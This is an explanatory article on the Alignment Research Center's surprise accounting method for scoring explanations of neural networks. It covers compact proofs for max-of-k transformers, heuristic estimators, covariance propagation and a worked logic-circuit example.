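# Surprise accounting for explanations of neural networks

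## Hypotheses about a network and estimates that stand in for proofs

Surprise accounting scores explanations of what a neural network does. The score is the sum, in bits, of how surprising the explanation's own coincidences are and how surprising the network's behaviour remains to someone who has the explanation. A lower score means a better explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group in Berkeley, California, introduced the method in 2024 in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

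The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover an algorithm that a person can follow from the numbers in a trained network. The field produces many explanations but has no agreed way to judge how good they are. ARC developed its score by starting with formal proof, the strictest way to check an explanation, and then moving to a looser kind of argument that estimates a quantity rather than proving a bound on it.

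### Graphs, losses and hypotheses

A neural network is a long arithmetic calculation, and a computational graph is a diagram of it. Each node stands for a quantity in the calculation, and arrows show which quantities are used to compute which others. For example, a very small graph might have two inputs, z₁ and z₂, one node that computes a = z₁ + z₂, another that computes b = 1 + z₂, and an output node that computes y = ab. If z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 3, then a, b and y take the values 5, 4 and 20, which are called the activations on that input. Real networks have far more nodes, and their arrows carry adjustable numbers called weights.

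Training changes the weights so as to reduce the loss, a measure of error. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, defines the loss of a network f as an expectation, that is, an average over the distribution from which the data come:

L(f) = E[ ‖f(x) − t‖² ]

where x is an input and t the right answer for it. If half the data give a squared error of 1 and the other half give 3, the loss is 2. Accuracy is an expectation as well, with 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. A question about how a network behaves is therefore, most of the time, a question about the size of some expectation.

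A hypothesis is a precise claim about which computations inside a network produce a given behaviour. For example, researchers have traced a neuron that responds to curves in image networks back to an earlier neuron that also responds to curves, and interpreted the weights between the two as the mechanism. To test such a claim, they usually ablate, or knock out, the parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant and check whether the behaviour survives. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, is a systematic version of this test.

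Such tests have been rather ad hoc. Setting an activation to zero, replacing it with its average and borrowing its value from another input are different interventions, and they can give different results. Whichever intervention is used, a hypothesis that names every part of the network as relevant passes because it leaves nothing to knock out, even though it explains nothing. ARC asks a related question, whether a lookup table counts as an explanation of a network that has memorised a set of facts. Answering it requires some way to penalise a hypothesis for its size and weigh that penalty against how much the hypothesis explains.

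### Surprise, entropy and divergence in bits

In information theory, an event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so an event with probability 1/8 has 3 bits of surprise. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so their surprises add. For example, two independent events with probabilities 1/8 and 1/4 have a combined surprise of 3 + 2 = 5 bits.

Entropy is the average surprise of a random outcome, −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because most of its tosses give the expected result.

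The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra surprise from expecting distribution Q when outcomes follow distribution P. Its formula is Σ p log₂(p/q). Someone who thinks the nine-in-ten coin is fair averages about 0.53 extra bits of surprise per toss.

### Proof as the strictest standard

A mathematical proof about a network avoids disputes over which ablation to run. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether a good hypothesis about the network could shorten such a proof. ARC funded the project.

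Their networks solve a task called max-of-k, which is to read k whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks are very small transformers (the architecture behind language models) with one layer and one attention head. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from the input positions, with weights that depend on what is at each position. The team chose k = 4, the longest input for which they could feasibly check every case (64⁴, or about 16.8 million), and trained 151 networks from different random starting points. The networks' average accuracy was 0.9992.

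The main hypothesis is that the head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The network's other parts, which deal with input order and a direct path around the head, should hardly matter. The usual kind of test supports this. When Gross and colleagues set the order-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

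To turn the hypothesis into a proof, they wrote procedures that take a network's weights and return a number, and proved that this number never exceeds the true accuracy of any network with this architecture. Running a procedure on a particular network therefore certifies a lower bound on its accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in that run. A mistaken hypothesis can make the bound loose but not false.

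The brute-force procedure runs the network on every input. It needs no hypothesis, and its bound is exact.

The cubic procedure uses the division of the network into attention, copying and direct path. It relies on a proof that if the network is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in them, it is also right on all the sequences that mix those numbers. The procedure therefore checks only the simple sequences, assuming the worst possible order for each. It is called cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

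Sub-cubic procedures use even less compute, too little to go through triples of numbers, so they rely on the whole hypothesis. Because small numbers get little attention, a procedure can group all sufficiently small ones together and assume the most damaging among them. Some variants also replace the table of attention scores with its dominant pattern ("larger number, more attention"), which is about 620 times as strong as the next one.

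| Procedure | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 |

Going from brute force to cubic cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next step cuts the work by only a further factor of sixteen, but accuracy falls by twenty-five points.

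The last row of the table shows how a proof can use knowledge of a network. Suppose we want the minimum of f + g, where f = −10s, g = 10s + r, s is 0 or 1, and r is 0.1 or −0.1. Minimising the two terms separately gives −10 − 0.1 = −10.1, because it assumes s = 1 in the first term and s = 0 in the second. Someone who knows that g depends mostly on s can move g's average over r, which is 10s, into the first term. The minimum of the first term is then 0 and that of the second is −0.1, so the bound of −0.1 is exact. This is the "mean+diff" trick, which doubled the proved accuracy on the max-of-4 networks with about the same amount of computation.

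Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation". An ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained parts of a network with something neutral, while a proof has to replace them with whatever would hurt performance most. How good the bound can be therefore depends on how much the hypothesis leaves unexplained. They tested this by comparing networks at a fixed proof length. Bounds were tighter for networks whose attention scores more closely followed the single dominant pattern, but even in the family of proofs with the clearest trend, this accounted for only about 41% of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it. It describes a verifier program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance.

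This grade consists of two numbers, length and tightness, with no fixed way to weigh one against the other. Whether a tightness of 0.70 with 2²¹ operations is better than 0.95 with 2²⁵ is therefore subjective. The two parts of ARC's score correspond roughly to length and tightness, but both are measured in bits, so they can be added.

### Why ARC gave up on proofs for large networks

The sub-cubic bounds are loose because they allow for small errors compounding. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. Approximating the finished product by its dominant pattern leaves a small error, but approximating each matrix first and allowing for the worst way the separate errors could combine gives a bound far above the actual error. Slides from a 2024 talk on the project at the Topos Institute give the error term as about 1.8 when computed exactly and about 97 when bounded recursively,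 one matrix at a time. With an allowance that large, the accuracy bound becomes trivial. The individual errors do not in fact combine in the worst way, but the authors know of no way to show this without multiplying out the matrices, which is the work the short proof was meant to save.

ARC considers this the general situation. A proof must account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each interaction becomes an error term that needs a worst-case bound. In the curve-detector example, a proof about the later neuron would have to rule out an "anti-curve-detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the earlier neuron's signal. Interpretability researchers assume there isn't one until someone points one out.

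This comes from a familiar difficulty in mathematics, that of proving that something has *no* structure. One of ARC's examples is the normality of π, the claim that every block of digits appears in π with its expected long-run frequency. According to Eurasia Review's *Pi*, mathematicians still only suspected this in December 2026. Another example is the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. ProofAtlas, a website for AI-assisted mathematics, has a machine-checked partial result from September 2026 and lists the full conjecture as open.

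In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) argue that such cases may be the rule. For example, a complicated function might assign 0 or 1 to each whole number without any pattern. If the values behave like coin tosses, then from some point on, the share of 1s among the values so far almost certainly stays above 1%. But a proof of this claim would have to rely on some pattern, and there is none, so the claim would be true and unprovable. For a finite network, a brute-force proof always exists, and the corresponding worry is that no proof is much shorter.

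One reply is that AI has made proofs much easier to produce. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the primes are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long in the proof language Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Hundreds of other long-standing problems had already been solved with AI since September. A team with such tools would try more than the 102 proof strategies that people devised for the max-of-4 networks in 2024.

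This argument has some merit, because the trade-off in the table records what one team found, and a better prover might find structure that the team overlooked. When Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short reason why errors fail to compound, they mean no short reason that a human could interpret, and a machine does not need the reason to be interpretable by humans. Several problems that looked out of reach in 2024 have also been solved since.

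Even so, the reply is mostly about the effort of writing a proof, while ARC's argument is about which proofs exist. If no short proof gives a tight bound, a faster author will not produce one. A proof about the primes can also draw on structure that mathematicians have found over centuries, and the incidental interactions in a trained network may have no such structure. Making proofs easier to write therefore probably raises the size of network for which proof is practical, though nobody has measured by how much on this problem. It gives no reason to think that a short proof can tightly bound the incidental interactions in a large network.

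### Estimating instead of proving

ARC's alternative is to assume a lack of structure where a proof would have to establish it. The rule, which Christiano and colleagues call the presumption of independence, is to treat two quantities as unrelated until an argument shows a relation between them. In symbols, the default estimate is

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y].

Mathematicians often reason this way. A random number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so a first guess at the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime, for a random x near N, is 1/(ln N)², which treats the two events as independent. The 2022 paper aimed to make such reasoning as definite as proof-checking.

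The central notion is a heuristic estimator, an algorithm G that takes a quantity Y and a set of arguments π and returns a best guess, written G(Y | π). *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no information about the digits, each is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 9 and averages 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and a proof that the next digit is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact answer.

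An estimator always returns a number, even when the arguments it is given are incomplete, whereas a proof-checker can't establish whether a statement is true from an incomplete argument. The quality of the estimate depends on the quality of those arguments.

Random sampling also gives an estimate at any stage and works very well for most purposes, but it shows that a network has some property without showing why. In the thesis, Wu separates *deductive* estimates, which start from the structure of a calculation, from *inductive* ones, such as sampling, which generalise from observed outputs. A sample of n inputs also gives almost no information about behaviour much rarer than one case in n.

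### Two propagation rules, worked by hand

The simplest estimator on a computational graph is mean propagation, which goes through the nodes in order and estimates the average value of each. It adds the averages of the two inputs at a sum, which is always correct, and multiplies them at a product, which applies the presumption of independence.

The small graph from above, with a = z₁ + z₂, b = 1 + z₂ and y = ab, is an example that Christiano and colleagues use. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent random numbers from the standard bell curve, with average 0 and variance 1. Then:

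- a has average 0 + 0 = 0
- b has average 1 + 0 = 1
- the estimate for y is 0 × 1 = 0

The true average of y is 1. Multiplying out gives y = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂ + z₂², where the first three terms each average 0 and z₂² averages 1. Mean propagation misses this because a and b both contain z₂ and so tend to rise and fall together.

Covariance propagation repairs the error. The covariance of two quantities measures how far they move together, and for any product the exact rule is

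average of ab = (average of a) × (average of b) + Cov(a, b).

The variables a and b share only z₂, which has variance 1, so Cov(a, b) = 1. The estimate for y is now 0 × 1 + 1 = 1.

A full version tracks the covariance of every pair of nodes, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the size of the graph. A *sparse* version tracks only the pairs on a list, called the argument π, and sets all other covariances to zero. If the list is empty, G(y | π) = 0. If it contains the pair (a, b), along with the pairs through which the covariance reaches a and b from z₂, then G(y | π) = 1. This second list amounts to a small hypothesis about the graph, that the output averages 1 because both factors depend on z₂.

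The match is exact only because the graph is so short. In a longer graph, the calculation also requires the covariance between a product and a third node, which depends on how three quantities vary together. Covariance propagation doesn't track this, so it assumes that the three follow a joint normal distribution. Cumulant propagation, an extension that ARC has since applied to wide networks, also tracks such higher-order relations.

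### Estimates that later arguments overturn

A heuristic estimate is defeasible, meaning that a further argument can overturn it, whereas a correct proof stays correct. No probability attached to the estimate covers this risk. Christiano and colleagues give an example with prime numbers. The reasoning that predicts many prime pairs x and x + 2 predicts just as many pairs x and x + 1, and infinitely many of them with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

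Other corrections are harder to spot. Applied to Fermat's equation a³ + b³ = c³, the same method gives a solution with probability 1. There is none, because solutions to this equation come in families that grow out of smaller solutions, a relation that takes skill to find. An estimate can also be badly off without any warning sign. Wu estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids by treating all 27 constraints (rows, columns and boxes) as independent, and gets 0.00003. Handling the nine boxes exactly and presuming independence only for rows and columns raises the estimate to about 15,000, but the true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

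A valid argument can make an estimate less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and nothing more is known, so the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the correct argument has made the estimate worse. Someone who picks arguments to mislead can usually succeed. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure will make an estimate robust, which is a weaker assurance than proof. The Sudoku figures give an idea of how much can be lost when the search is incomplete.

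### What a good estimator should satisfy

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a general estimator ought to have, and state four of them precisely. The estimate of a constant should be that constant. Estimates should be linear, so that the estimate for X + Y is the sum of the estimates for X and Y. Estimates should respect proofs, so if an argument contains a proof that a quantity is never negative, the estimate should not be negative either. Repeating or reordering arguments should not change the estimate. The paper states the other two properties only informally, since both rest on an undefined idea of what counts as a reason to think two things are related. They are that irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate and that the estimator should presume independence by default. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

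Sparse covariance propagation breaks the rule about proofs. Take three quantities X, Y and Z, each with average 0 and variance 1, where X and Y have covariance 0.9 and so do Y and Z. If the method hasn't tracked the covariance of X and Z, it assumes that covariance is 0. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, but the average of a square cannot be negative. The sensible guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which changes the estimate to 0.42. This fix is computationally practical for covariances, but the authors knew of no fix for relations among many quantities at once that avoids an exponential increase in computation.

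The 2024 paper adds a requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Christiano and colleagues give this two forms. *Iterated estimation* says that, for a set of arguments Π and a smaller set Π′ inside it,

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

In the digits example, the best guess of the estimate after seeing the proof about √101 should be 90, the same as the present estimate. If the best guess were 90.5, the present estimate should already be 90.5. *Error orthogonality* also requires the error in one estimate to be uncorrelated, according to the estimator itself, with its estimate of anything else. Any such correlation could be used to improve the first estimate.

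The authors note problems with both forms. An estimator could satisfy the first simply by treating expressions that contain G as a special case, and it is unwieldy to work out what a complicated algorithm estimates about its own output. So they also tried a more objective version, in which errors must average out over a known distribution of problems. They showed that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard for one basic problem, estimating the expected product of several jointly normal (bell-curved) variables. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. Approximate accuracy is achievable under certain assumptions, but they left the general case open.

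G in its general form therefore remains a specification. The *Research update* on the 2024 paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes it as a hypothetical algorithm. ARC has since turned to estimators for particular types of network. Its *Competing with sampling* keeps the letter π but writes G with a subscript M for the architecture, and ARC now uses the term "mechanistic estimates" for nearly the same thing.

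### A heuristic estimate for max-of-k

Even without a general G, it is possible to build an estimator for a single network. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, did this for max-of-k while visiting ARC. The network has the same design as those in the proofs but takes ten distinct numbers as input. There are about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs, far too many to check one by one. Wu estimates its soft accuracy, the average probability that the network assigns to the right answer.

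The method follows the hypothesis through the network. For each possible value of the largest number, Wu works out the distribution of the attention scores, then the attention weights, then the output scores, and finally the probability on the right answer. Ten numbers represent each distribution, each the average of one tenth of it. The early steps are exact apart from this rounding. Wu first applies the presumption of independence to the attention scores of different positions, when combining them into weights, and then to the separate contributions to each output score, when adding them up. The calculation roughly mirrors the cubic proof, but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. It takes about three seconds.

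On the fully trained network, Wu's estimate was 0.99992 and the true soft accuracy was 0.99990. The cubic proof certified an accuracy of 0.9531 for networks whose accuracy was 0.9992. The two results differ in input length, choice of inputs and kind of accuracy, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much ARC gained by giving up certainty. The accuracy of a network that is almost always right is also easy to estimate, since a guess of 1 would have been nearly as close. Wu's estimate implies an error rate of 0.00008, which is a fifth below the true rate of 0.00010.

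In a second, more telling test, Wu added random noise to every weight in 100 copies of the network, then used the hypothesis to estimate each copy's accuracy from its weights alone. The estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Wu had not used these results to choose changes to the method, so tuning is unlikely to explain the fit. However, using more than ten bins consistently lowered the estimates, and the experimenter chooses the number of bins.

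The total surprise in an explanation of this network should not exceed what the search that produced the network could account for, which is roughly the number of its parameters. Wu had not calculated the total, but strongly suspected that the estimate, though accurate, exceeded this limit.

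## The two-part score, worked on a small logic circuit

Wu could suspect that the max-of-k estimate contained too much surprise because there is a rule for adding surprise up. Jacob Hilton set it out in the 2024 post that introduced the method for the Alignment Research Center:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is the total, in bits, for everything about the network that had to turn out a particular way for the explanation to fit. If an explanation relies on a weight being positive, and the weight could just as easily have been negative, that adds 1 bit. Anything that follows from facts already counted adds nothing. For example, once an explanation has established what one part of a network outputs, checking that output on a particular input adds no surprise. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, a 2026 post about very small trained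 networks, rewriting a network in an exactly equivalent form also adds nothing, because the rewriting would work whatever the weights were.

The surprise that remains given the explanation is calculated from the probability the explanation assigns to the network's behaviour. An explanation that makes the behaviour certain leaves 0 bits.

The two amounts trade off, as the length and tightness of a proof do. An empty explanation uses no bits and leaves all the surprise in place, like the null proof that Gross and colleagues put at the opposite extreme from brute force. An exhaustive explanation leaves no surprise but takes many bits. Because both amounts are measured in bits, making an explanation 10 bits longer is worthwhile if it removes more than 10 bits of remaining surprise. Statisticians have similar scores, such as the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes a model for its parameters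 as well as its misfit, and the closely related minimum description length.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's worked example is a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT reverses a single value. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, which take the same 8 inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine the results, and one gate produces the half's output. A final gate combines the two outputs, for 15 gates in all. Any wire into a gate may have a NOT on it.

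The gates and NOTs look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE on all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. To price an explanation of this, Hilton treats each gate as a coin toss between AND and OR, and each NOT as a coin toss between present and absent. (This is a choice of reference class, and other choices would give other prices.)

With no explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so it has 1 bit of surprise. The total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.

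A very simple explanation is that the final gate is an OR. Stating this takes 1 bit, since the gate might have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times in four, so each output now has log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise, and the 256 outputs together have 106.25 bits. The total is 107.25 bits. The explanation is far from a proof, because on its own it predicts that about 64 of the outputs will be FALSE.

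### Why the pattern of NOTs helps so little

Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. On the wires that bring in the 8 inputs, exactly one of each pair carries a NOT. On all later wires, either both carry a NOT or neither does. The two wires into the final gate also count as a pair, so there are 15 pairs, of which 8 differ and 7 match. Each pair was equally likely to differ or match, so the pattern adds 15 bits of surprise. The final gate being an OR adds 1 more, for a total of 16.

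The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree, which is useful because an OR gate outputs FALSE only when both its inputs are FALSE. We can measure this tendency with a correlation, which here is the share of cases where two wires agree minus the share where they disagree. Each pair of wires into the leftmost gates always disagrees, so its correlation is −1.

The gates then weaken the correlation. Suppose a gate in the top half receives a and b, and its counterpart receives NOT a and NOT b. Nobody has yet noticed a pattern in the gates themselves, so four pairings are equally likely:

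| Top gate | Bottom gate | How often the outputs agree | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | OR | Never | −1 |
| OR | AND | Never | −1 |
| AND | AND | Half the time | 0 |
| OR | OR | Half the time | 0 |

Two AND gates, for example, both output FALSE when a and b differ, but give opposite outputs when a and b are the same. The average over the four pairings is −0.5. A NOT on both wires reverses both values, so it doesn't change whether they agree.

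In the next layer the incoming correlation is −0.5. Pairings of different gates give −0.5625 and pairings of identical gates give +0.0625, which average −0.25. In general, if the incoming correlation is c, different gates give −(1 − c)²/4, identical gates give (1 + c)²/4, and the average is c/2. The correlation therefore halves at each of the three layers, from −1 to −0.5, then −0.25, then −0.125 on the wires into the last gate.

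If those two wires were independent, both would be FALSE a quarter of the time. With correlation c the chance is (1 + c)/4, which is 0.21875 when c is −0.125. The final gate therefore outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125, and the 256 outputs have 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits of surprise. Adding the 16 bits of explanation gives a total of 107.17 bits. The extra 15 bits of explanation reduce the surprise by just over 15 bits, which lowers the total by 0.08 bits.

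### How the pattern of gates completes the account

Also, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. There are 7 such pairs, so noticing this pattern adds 7 bits to the explanation's part of the score. The pattern rules out pairings of identical gates, which were the only ones that weakened the correlation, so the correlation now stays at −1 throughout.

De Morgan's laws, two basic rules of logic, give the same result without any averages:

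- NOT (a AND b) is the same as (NOT a) OR (NOT b)
- NOT (a OR b) is the same as (NOT a) AND (NOT b)

If you swap the ANDs and ORs in the top half and negate all its inputs, you get a circuit that always gives the opposite output. The bottom half is this circuit. So for every input, one of the two halves outputs TRUE, and the final OR does too. The explanation takes 23 bits to state and leaves no remaining surprise.

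| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

How much a pattern lowers the total depends on which other patterns have already been noticed. Noticing the pattern of gates before the pattern of NOTs would have raised the total by 7 bits, to 114.25, because random NOTs on the last two wires make the halves independent again. Together, the two patterns take 22 bits to describe and remove 106 bits of surprise. A search that examined one pattern at a time and kept only those that lowered the total could easily miss this explanation, because it would have to find the pattern of NOTs first, and that pattern alone lowers the total by only 0.08 of a bit.

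### Outputs scored as if they were independent

Every total in the table multiplies the surprise of one output by 256. This treats the outputs as independent for someone who has the explanation, but in a circuit this small they are closely related. If you choose the gates and NOTs at random, about 1 in 20 circuits of this shape will output TRUE on every input.

We can work this out layer by layer. Say that a wire and its counterpart *cover* each other if at least one of them is TRUE on every input, and let p be the chance of this. For the wires that bring in the inputs, p is 1/2, the chance that exactly one of the two carries a NOT. Higher up, it depends on the gates:

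- The outputs of two OR gates cover each other if either of the two pairs of wires feeding them does, which has probability 2p − p².
- The outputs of an AND and an OR need both pairs to do so, which has probability p².
- The outputs of two AND gates never cover each other.

Averaging over the four pairings gives (2p + p²)/4. So p falls from 0.5 to 0.3125, then to 0.181, and then to 0.098 for the two complete halves. The final gate must also be an OR, which halves the chance to 0.049.

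An event with probability 0.049 has 4.3 bits of surprise, so by this measure the behaviour is much less surprising than its 23-bit explanation. The 256-bit figure assumes that the outputs are independent, so it doesn't measure how rare such circuits are. Some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid, because nobody can do an exact count for a network of realistic size. But assuming independence makes the drop from 256 bits to 23 look like a bigger achievement than it is.

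The same problem comes up in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), which tries to state precisely that surprising facts about circuits have explanations. ARC first tried the property in Hilton's example, that a circuit always outputs TRUE, but dropped it partly because random circuits do not behave like random functions. Random circuits of some natural kinds, such as deep layered circuits, mostly give the same output on every input, so it is not surprising when one always outputs TRUE.

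The score also depends on how many outputs there are to explain. If only 40 of the 256 inputs had been tested, the cruder explanation, which uses only the final OR gate, would have totalled 1 + 16.6 = 17.6 bits, less than the full pattern's 23. From 54 tested inputs onwards, the full pattern has the lower total. It specifies the output for every input, so with 54 tested it also predicts the outputs for the other 202. This matters for real networks, where testing every input is infeasible and explanations have to be scored on a sample.

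### When to stop looking

The table doesn't show whether an even better explanation exists. Hilton's test is to compare the total surprise with the bits of optimization, which measure how strongly the circuit was selected from all possible circuits. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

Selection can account for only so many coincidences. If an explanation relies on 100 coincidences and selection was only strong enough to produce 23, the others either happened by luck, which is very unlikely, or have some connection that the explanation has missed. Once the total is down to 23, selection can account for all of them.

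In this case Hilton knew how strong the selection was, having built the circuit. The top half was random. Hilton then copied it, negated the copy using De Morgan's laws, and joined the two halves with an OR gate. We can check the figure of 23 by counting. The circuit has 15 gates and 30 wires that may carry a NOT, which makes 45 two-way choices. The pattern leaves 22 of them free:

- 7 gates in the top half
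- 14 possible NOTs in the top half
- 1 choice for the last two wires, which may both carry a NOT or both go without

The other 23 are fixed, so one circuit in 2²³, or about 8.4 million, fits the pattern. The total surprise of the best explanation is also 23 bits.

Hilton added that a better explanation might exist if the construction was accidentally redundant, and it was. De Morgan's laws let us push all the NOTs back to the input wires, swapping gates between AND and OR along the way. The rewritten circuit does the same thing with only 31 choices, one for each of its 15 gates and 16 input wires. The explanation now needs the final OR, 7 pairs of opposite gates and 8 pairs of opposite inputs, which is 16 bits. If the rewriting adds no bits, as in ARC's *AlgZoo*, the total falls from 23 to 16. The bits of optimization also fall to 16 on the rewritten circuit, because the other 7 went into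 matching NOTs that the rewriting removes.

Even 16 bits is more than necessary. Hilton made the bottom half the exact opposite of the top half, but the rewritten circuit would still always output TRUE if each pair of gates merely contained at least one OR. Each pair has a 3/4 probability of meeting this condition, so the 7 pairs contribute 2.9 bits instead of 7, and the total drops to about 12. A match between the two numbers is therefore a good reason to stop searching, but it does not guarantee that the explanation has the lowest possible total.

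The bits of optimization also depend on how the circuit was selected. Someone who drew random circuits until one always output TRUE would need about 20 attempts, which is 4.3 bits of optimization, and would almost never end up with Hilton's pattern. Because the strength of selection is hard to measure for trained networks, ARC uses the number of bits in the weights as an upper limit on the bits of optimization. ARC calls an explanation a "full understanding" when the total surprise is as low as the bits of optimization.

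ARC hopes that such an understanding is always possible. It bases this hope on a principle of the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. In 2025, ARC settled on a version of the principle for reversible circuits, which are built from gates that can run backwards. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, the chance of this would be about e^(−2ⁿ), which is less than one in 70 trillion for n = 5.

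ARC conjectures that there is an efficient program for checking advice about circuits. For every circuit with this property, the program would accept some reasonably short piece of advice, but for 99% of random circuits it would accept no advice. The advice serves as an explanation, though the conjecture doesn't require that a person would recognise it as one. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that neural networks can be explained in its sense and look for a different research direction.

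### Explanations that are not proofs, and lookup tables

The 23-bit explanation is also a proof that the circuit always outputs TRUE. Hilton points out that the best explanation need not be a proof, and gives the example of a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that its outputs look random. If such a circuit outputs TRUE on about half its inputs, the best available explanation is probably that the outputs behave like coin tosses. This explanation takes almost no bits to state and predicts the right share of TRUE outputs, but it is not a proof, and there may be no proof much shorter than running the circuit on every input.

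The score also handles hypotheses that explain nothing because they include everything. For Hilton's circuit, such a hypothesis would list all 45 choices. The outputs follow from the list, so no surprise remains and the total is 45 bits, almost twice the total for the full pattern. This is still better than the two partial explanations at 107 bits, because the circuit is small compared with the 256 outputs to be explained.

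A lookup table is harder to judge, because sometimes no better explanation exists. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts. With no explanation, its answers have 1,000 bits of surprise. A table of the answers has 1,000 bits of surprise itself and leaves none in the answers, so the total is unchanged. But training had to fix about 1,000 bits to store those facts. Since the total surprise matches these bits of optimization, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Hilton concludes that a lookup table is good enough in such a case.

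If the facts have something in common, the lookup table is no longer an acceptable explanation. Suppose a rule that takes 50 bits to state gives the same answer as the network on 980 of the 1,000 questions. Identifying each of the 20 exceptions takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000, so the rule and its exceptions take about 250 bits. The lookup table is still just as accurate, but it takes about four times as many bits.

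## What an explanation costs in bits

A reader of Hilton's post objected that 1 bit was too little for the circuit's final OR gate, because an explanation must also specify which gate is the OR. Specifying the gate takes log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 more bits with 15 gates, and about 20 more with a million.

Hilton replied that the number of bits of surprise depends on a reference class, which here consists of circuits whose gates and NOTs are all random. Half of these circuits end in an OR, so finding an OR at the end has 1 bit of surprise, however many bits it takes to identify that gate.

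The objection still partly holds if the explainer can choose which facts to mention. Suppose 1,000 coin tosses are each worth +1 or −1, and an explanation can reveal any toss using 1 bit. Revealing 20 tosses that came up +1 uses 20 bits and raises the estimate of the total from 0 to 20, even if the true total is 0. Counting the bits needed to specify which 20 tosses to reveal would add about 138 bits.

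### The choice of reference class

Hilton conceded that it was somewhat arbitrary to consider only ANDs and ORs, and called this an obstruction to formalizing both heuristic explanations and surprise accounting. The choice can considerably change the number of bits an explanation takes. A gate with two inputs can compute any of 16 functions, since there are four combinations of inputs and the output can be TRUE or FALSE for each. Hilton's gates, with their optional NOTs, can compute only 8 of these. If the reference class allowed all 16, each of the 7 gates in the bottom half would take 4 bits instead of 3, and the final gate would take 3 instead of 2. The same explanation would then take 31 bits instead of 23.

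The problem is worse for neural networks, whose weights are continuous. Suppose an explanation relies on a weight being within 0.1 of 5. Specifying this takes about 22 bits if weights in the reference class follow a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, but only about 7 bits if the standard deviation is 5.

Hilton also wants to allow explanations that use other reference classes, combine several, or rely on "subjective" ones that match no precise probability distribution. Some restriction is necessary, because if the reference class contained only the actual circuit, all its features and behaviour would be certain in advance. The total surprise and the bits of optimization would then both be 0, so an empty explanation would pass Hilton's test for when to stop looking.

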